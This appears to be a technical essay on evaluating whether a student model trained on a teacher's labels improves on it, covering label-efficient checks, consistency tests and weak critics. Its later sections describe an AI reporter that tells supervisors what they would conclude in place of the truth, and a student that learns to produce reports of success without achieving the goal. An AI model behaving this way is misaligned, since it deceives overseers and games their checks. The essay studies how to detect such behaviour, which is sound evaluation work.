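The misfit theorem may help, since it gives a student's gain in terms of how far the student departs from its teacher. But it assumes that the student can represent the truth, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example where the student can't. Each case has three independent features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random. The teacher's output is 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so unlimited training on the teacher's labels makes its output 2u + z. The two outputs differ by v, whose square is always 1, so the misfit is 1.

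Suppose the truth is ½u + v in World 1 and its negative, −½u − v, in World 2. A model's error is the average squared difference between its output and the truth. In World 1, the teacher's output minus the truth is 1.5u + z. This is ±2.5 half the time and ±0.5 the other half, so the error is (6.25 + 0.25)/2 = 3.25. Squaring each feature's coefficient and adding the results gives the same answer, because the features are independent.

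| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Teacher minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Teacher's error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Student's gain over teacher | −1 | 3 |

The student ignores v, which makes it less accurate than the teacher in World 1, where the teacher uses v correctly, and more accurate in World 2, where the teacher uses v backwards. Without correct labels, a developer would see the same outputs in both worlds, even after training more students on the teacher's labels. Any rule for deciding whether the student improved must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

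The problem also arises with a better teacher than the one in this example, which may look contrived because a model that always answers zero would have an error of only 1.25. Suppose the truth is either 4u + z + v or 2u + z − v. The teacher's error is now 4 in both cases, and the ceiling model's error is 1 in both, because it misses only v. The student's gain is still −1 in the first case and 3 in the second. So even the exact errors of the teacher and the ceiling model are not enough to determine whether the student improved on the teacher.

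### Assumptions that would settle it

For any student and teacher, with squared errors,

gain = average of teacher² − average of student² − 2 × average of [truth × (teacher − student)].

The first two averages need no labels, and in the example they are 6 and 5. If c is the number in front of v in the truth, the last term is 2c, so the gain is 1 − 2c. Everything depends on c, and several assumptions would pin it down well enough:

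- **The student can represent the truth.** Then c is 0 and the gain equals the misfit, as in the misfit theorem.
- **The student can almost represent the truth.** For a student with a linear final layer and unlimited teacher labels, the gain is at least misfit − 2√(misfit × ceiling model's error). This is positive if the ceiling model's error is less than a quarter of the misfit. With a misfit of 0.15 and a ceiling error of 0.01, the gain is at least 0.07. The looser inequalities in the proof by Charikar and colleagues guaranteed no gain for those figures.
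- **The teacher's training rule is known.** If the teacher was a least-squares fit to unlimited correct labels, with v among its inputs, its weight on v would be correct. Then c is 1 and the student is worse. Language models don't follow a rule this simple.

Unlabeled data can't confirm any of these assumptions. Having several teachers whose errors are unrelated helps decide how much weight to give each, but doesn't show whether a student beats its teacher.

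### What a few correct labels buy

Only one average is missing from the formula, so a few correct labels can help a lot. In the example, a single correct label is enough to tell the worlds apart, because multiplying it by v gives 0.5 or 1.5 in World 1 and −0.5 or −1.5 in World 2.

Real labels are noisier, and real gains are usually closer to zero. Suppose the product of label and v has a standard deviation of 1 and the true gain is 0.4, which means that c is 0.3. The developer has to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5, where the gain would be zero. The developer needs 100 labels for that difference to be twice the standard error, or 400 if the true gain is 0.2. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the size of the true gain.

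The student's size doesn't appear in this calculation, because there is only one average to estimate however many weights the student has. More labels are needed when there are several unknown averages, or undecided directions, as can happen when a developer compares many teachers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* simulated this, allowing a 10% chance of getting any comparison wrong. When all the comparisons depended on the same unknown average, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 comparisons or 256. When each depended on a different average, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

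A random sample of labeled cases can miss rare kinds of case. If 1% of cases involve an unusual situation, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time. A developer who knows about such cases should sample them separately.

Researchers can also use correct labels to improve the student, for example by training the trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, but they can't then reuse those labels for the final test.

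### Labeling only the disagreements

Only disagreements affect the difference between two models' accuracies, so labels for the other cases are wasted. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, built a method for checking model updates on this fact. A simple version for a student and its teacher has four steps:

1. Run both models on a large random sample of unlabeled cases and record where they disagree.
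2. Choose how many disagreements to label, and draw that many at random before anyone sees a label.
3. Have someone supply the correct answers without knowing which model gave which answer.
4. Subtract the share of cases where only the teacher was right from the share where only the student was right, and multiply by the disagreement rate.

Suppose the models disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 cases, a rate of 12%, and experts label 200 of the disagreements. Only the student is right on 116 (58%), only the teacher on 68 (34%), and neither on 16. The student's estimated lead is 0.12 × (0.58 − 0.34), or 2.9 points. Its standard error is

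0.12 × √((0.58 + 0.34 − 0.24²)/200) = 0.0079,

or about 0.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 4.4 points, so the student is very probably better. The disagreement rate is also an estimate, but with 10,000 cases its uncertainty barely changes the interval. Labeling cases at random, without regard to disagreement, would take nearly nine times as many labels for the same precision.

In Balachandran's experiments, checks that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when every sampled case was labeled. Some checks needed none, because two models that disagree on 0.5% of cases can't differ in accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Most of the updates being checked were small, such as retraining a model or storing its weights less precisely. Checking a student that disagrees with its teacher on 30% of cases would save only about two thirds of the labels.

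The savings are also limited. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the smallest difference that matters. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 12% of cases, and a developer wants to rule out a one-point deficit with at most a 5% risk of error. Balachandran proves that any method needs at least 76 labels on average, and that any method that ignores the disagreements needs at least 636. The proof again compares two scenarios that can't be told apart without labels.

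How the team chooses cases to label matters as much as how many it chooses. If the team labels a case because a user complained about the student's answer, the estimate will be biased against the student. The team also can't keep adding labels until the ordinary 95% interval excludes zero, because repeated checking makes that result more likely to occur by chance. Balachandran's full method uses wider intervals that stay valid no matter when the team stops.

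Labeling only the examples where models disagree works for comparing accuracy but not for every measure. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports that labeling every disagreement was enough to determine which model was most accurate in all 108 conditions tested. It was never enough to determine which was best on a measure that also used the models' confidence, because two models can give the same answer with different confidence.

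*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) makes a similar point about F1, a score that combines the share of real positives a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Suppose the student says yes and the teacher says no on 22 cases, of which 10 are truly yes, and both are right on everything else. The teacher is more accurate by two cases. If the other cases include 10 true positives, the student has the better F1 score, 0.77 against 0.67, but if they include 100, the teacher is slightly ahead, 0.952 against 0.948. Comparing F1 scores therefore requires labeling some cases where the models agree. Even so, settling such comparisons to within 0.01 took an average of 75 labels out of a possible 500.

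Balachandran's theory also doesn't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, and it is hard to apply to policies that act over many steps. Two household robots, for example, will almost always differ in some action, so nearly every episode counts as a disagreement, and examining only the disagreements reduces the work very little.

### Choosing when to stop training

Developers often stop training when performance on held-out labels peaks. If those labels come from the teacher, this method favours the checkpoint that agrees with the teacher most. Students A and B in the earlier copying example could be two checkpoints from the same run, with B saved first. B is more accurate, but A agrees with the teacher more often, so a developer using teacher labels would choose A.

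In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping training at the best point according to correct labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. Using teacher labels to choose the stopping point gained only about a third as much, or roughly 5 points.

A few correct labels can also help. Neighbouring checkpoints usually give the same answer, so a developer can label only cases where they differ. If two checkpoints disagree on 5% of cases, labelling 50 of those disagreements estimates the difference in accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.7 points. The final comparison with the teacher still needs fresh labels.

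### Misfit and consistency

Without correct labels, developers rely on substitute measures. Misfit is the easiest to compute, but it predicts improvement only if most of the teacher's labels that the student fails to fit are wrong. Charikar and colleagues' rule of choosing the student with the smallest teacher error minus misfit doesn't avoid this problem. If all the students have the same teacher, the rule picks the one with the largest misfit, which could be a student that learned nothing. Misfit is better at ruling out a large improvement, because a small misfit means the student is nearly a copy of its teacher.

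Consistency checks compare a model's answers to related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

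The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't affect who should win, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of these inconsistencies by a factor of three to seven. Leela was more consistent when it played more strongly, but it still made mistakes that a beginner could recognize.

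Inconsistency gives a minimum error rate. If a student changes its yes-or-no answer on 8% of pairs of equivalent questions, it must be wrong on at least 4% of all the questions in the pairs. This assumes that the rephrased questions have the same correct answer. Consistency does not give a maximum error rate, because a model that always answers yes is perfectly consistent. A student that is more consistent than its teacher may therefore still be less accurate.

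People can be consistently wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), annotators guessed which of two blog posts had a male author. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. The paper's method searches, without human labels, for answers that fit together well according to the model. It did no better than guessing when the "right" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

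Methods of this kind assume that the truth is the most prominent pattern in the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. In one test, a model saw correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, along with a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political claims were factually correct, almost all the methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead. Many were also as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. The study didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so it is only indirect evidence about distilled students. Still, a developer without correct labels would have had no warning of these failures.

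### Easier cases and the human simulator

Another option is to test the student on cases simple enough for people to check. This assumes that the student behaves the same way on hard cases as on easy ones, and there is a specific reason to doubt it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. People train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only situations they fully understand. A reporter that reports what the system has worked out about the diamond would give perfect answers in training, but so would a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, for example because a thief has put a picture of the diamond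 in front of the camera.

Suppose people can reliably answer 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are right on half of the other 200. An honest student that knows all the answers gets 1,000 right, while a human simulator gets 900. Both score 100% on the 800 easy questions. If the developers also use human answers to grade the hard questions, the simulator scores 100% across all 1,000 and the honest student scores 90%. Training on those answers would push the student towards simulation.

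Nobody knows in advance which kind of reporter training will produce. Christiano and colleagues think a training method should rule out the possibility of a simulator, but they don't predict that training will produce one. They also think it plausible that the honest reporter would be more natural to learn, since the system must already understand the situation to predict the video.

Experiments on moving from easy tasks to hard ones have had mixed results. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%, although a different method reached 75% with the same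 model. The easy task alone would not have shown which model would do well on the hard one.

A student can also learn more than its answers show. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the students' internal activity. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, noticeably better than the students' own answers. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on models without the fine-tuning, and full training on correct labels reached 82%. Because this method needs correct labels, it doesn't solve the problem of judging improvement without them.

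An evaluator can test whether a student is simulating its supervisors by creating cases that would fool them but where the evaluator knows the truth. In the vault, the evaluator could secretly swap the diamond for a fake. A student that reports the diamond safe, when it has enough information to know otherwise, is probably saying what its supervisors would say. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the student may have learned to predict what a better-informed person would say. It could still give wrong answers in cases that fool the evaluator too.

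### Later labels and reported success

Some answers become available later. Anyone can score a forecast after the event, and experts given a month instead of a minute may be able to settle a question. This works if the answer arrives in time to be useful and doesn't depend on the student's output. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a suspect is in jail, nobody can check a prediction that they will commit another crime. If judges jail everyone the student flags as dangerous, nobody can identify its false alarms.

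Experts also have to be reliable on the cases where student and teacher disagree. If they mislabel 20% of yes-or-no disagreements at random, the student's measured lead shrinks by 40% but keeps its sign. Mistakes that favour the teacher are worse because they can reverse the result. If the student is right in 60% of disagreements but experts reject a third of its correct answers as implausible, they credit it with only 40%, and the teacher appears better. The risk is greater when the teacher is a person with training similar to the experts'.

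For some tasks, we can measure success from the outcome without judging the individual steps. Two chess programs can play each other, and the result shows which is stronger even if no human understands the moves. This is probably the best substitute for correct answers when the rules define success completely. Match results can still miss rare blunders, as Leela's inconsistencies show.

Outside games, a report of success may be only a proxy for the real goal. A program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, and a camera can show a diamond in a vault when it is no longer there. If training rewards the report, the student may learn to produce it without achieving the goal. The evaluator should use checks that played no part in training, such as new software tests or a physical inspection of the vault, and inspect some of the reported successes by hand.

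### Weak critics

A supervisor who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the conditions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. On an instruction-following test, success on a single attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On competition mathematics it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, although the critic scored only 40.0%.

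Some of this gain may come from revising rather than from the criticism. The study didn't include a control in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model's success rate was 77.8% alone and 88.0% even with a critique selected for having spoiled a correct answer.

The method assumes that critiques don't mislead, or that someone can filter out the ones that do. On science questions with four attempts each, the success rate was 74.8% without critiques, 80.3% with a critique that had previously fixed a wrong answer, and 68.2% with one that had previously made a right answer wrong. Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would with a critique, but they kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so their training still depended on correct answers, even though the critic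 didn't supply them.

That training gave less clear results for science than for following instructions. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. Without correct answers, a developer would not have known which checkpoint to keep.

For evaluation, a critic is most useful when it identifies a flaw that a person can verify, such as a missing condition or a faulty step. A confirmed flaw is good evidence against an answer, but a critic that finds no flaw may have missed one. If the critic misses the same mistakes as the supervisor, a student that copies the supervisor's answers will also pass the critic's review.
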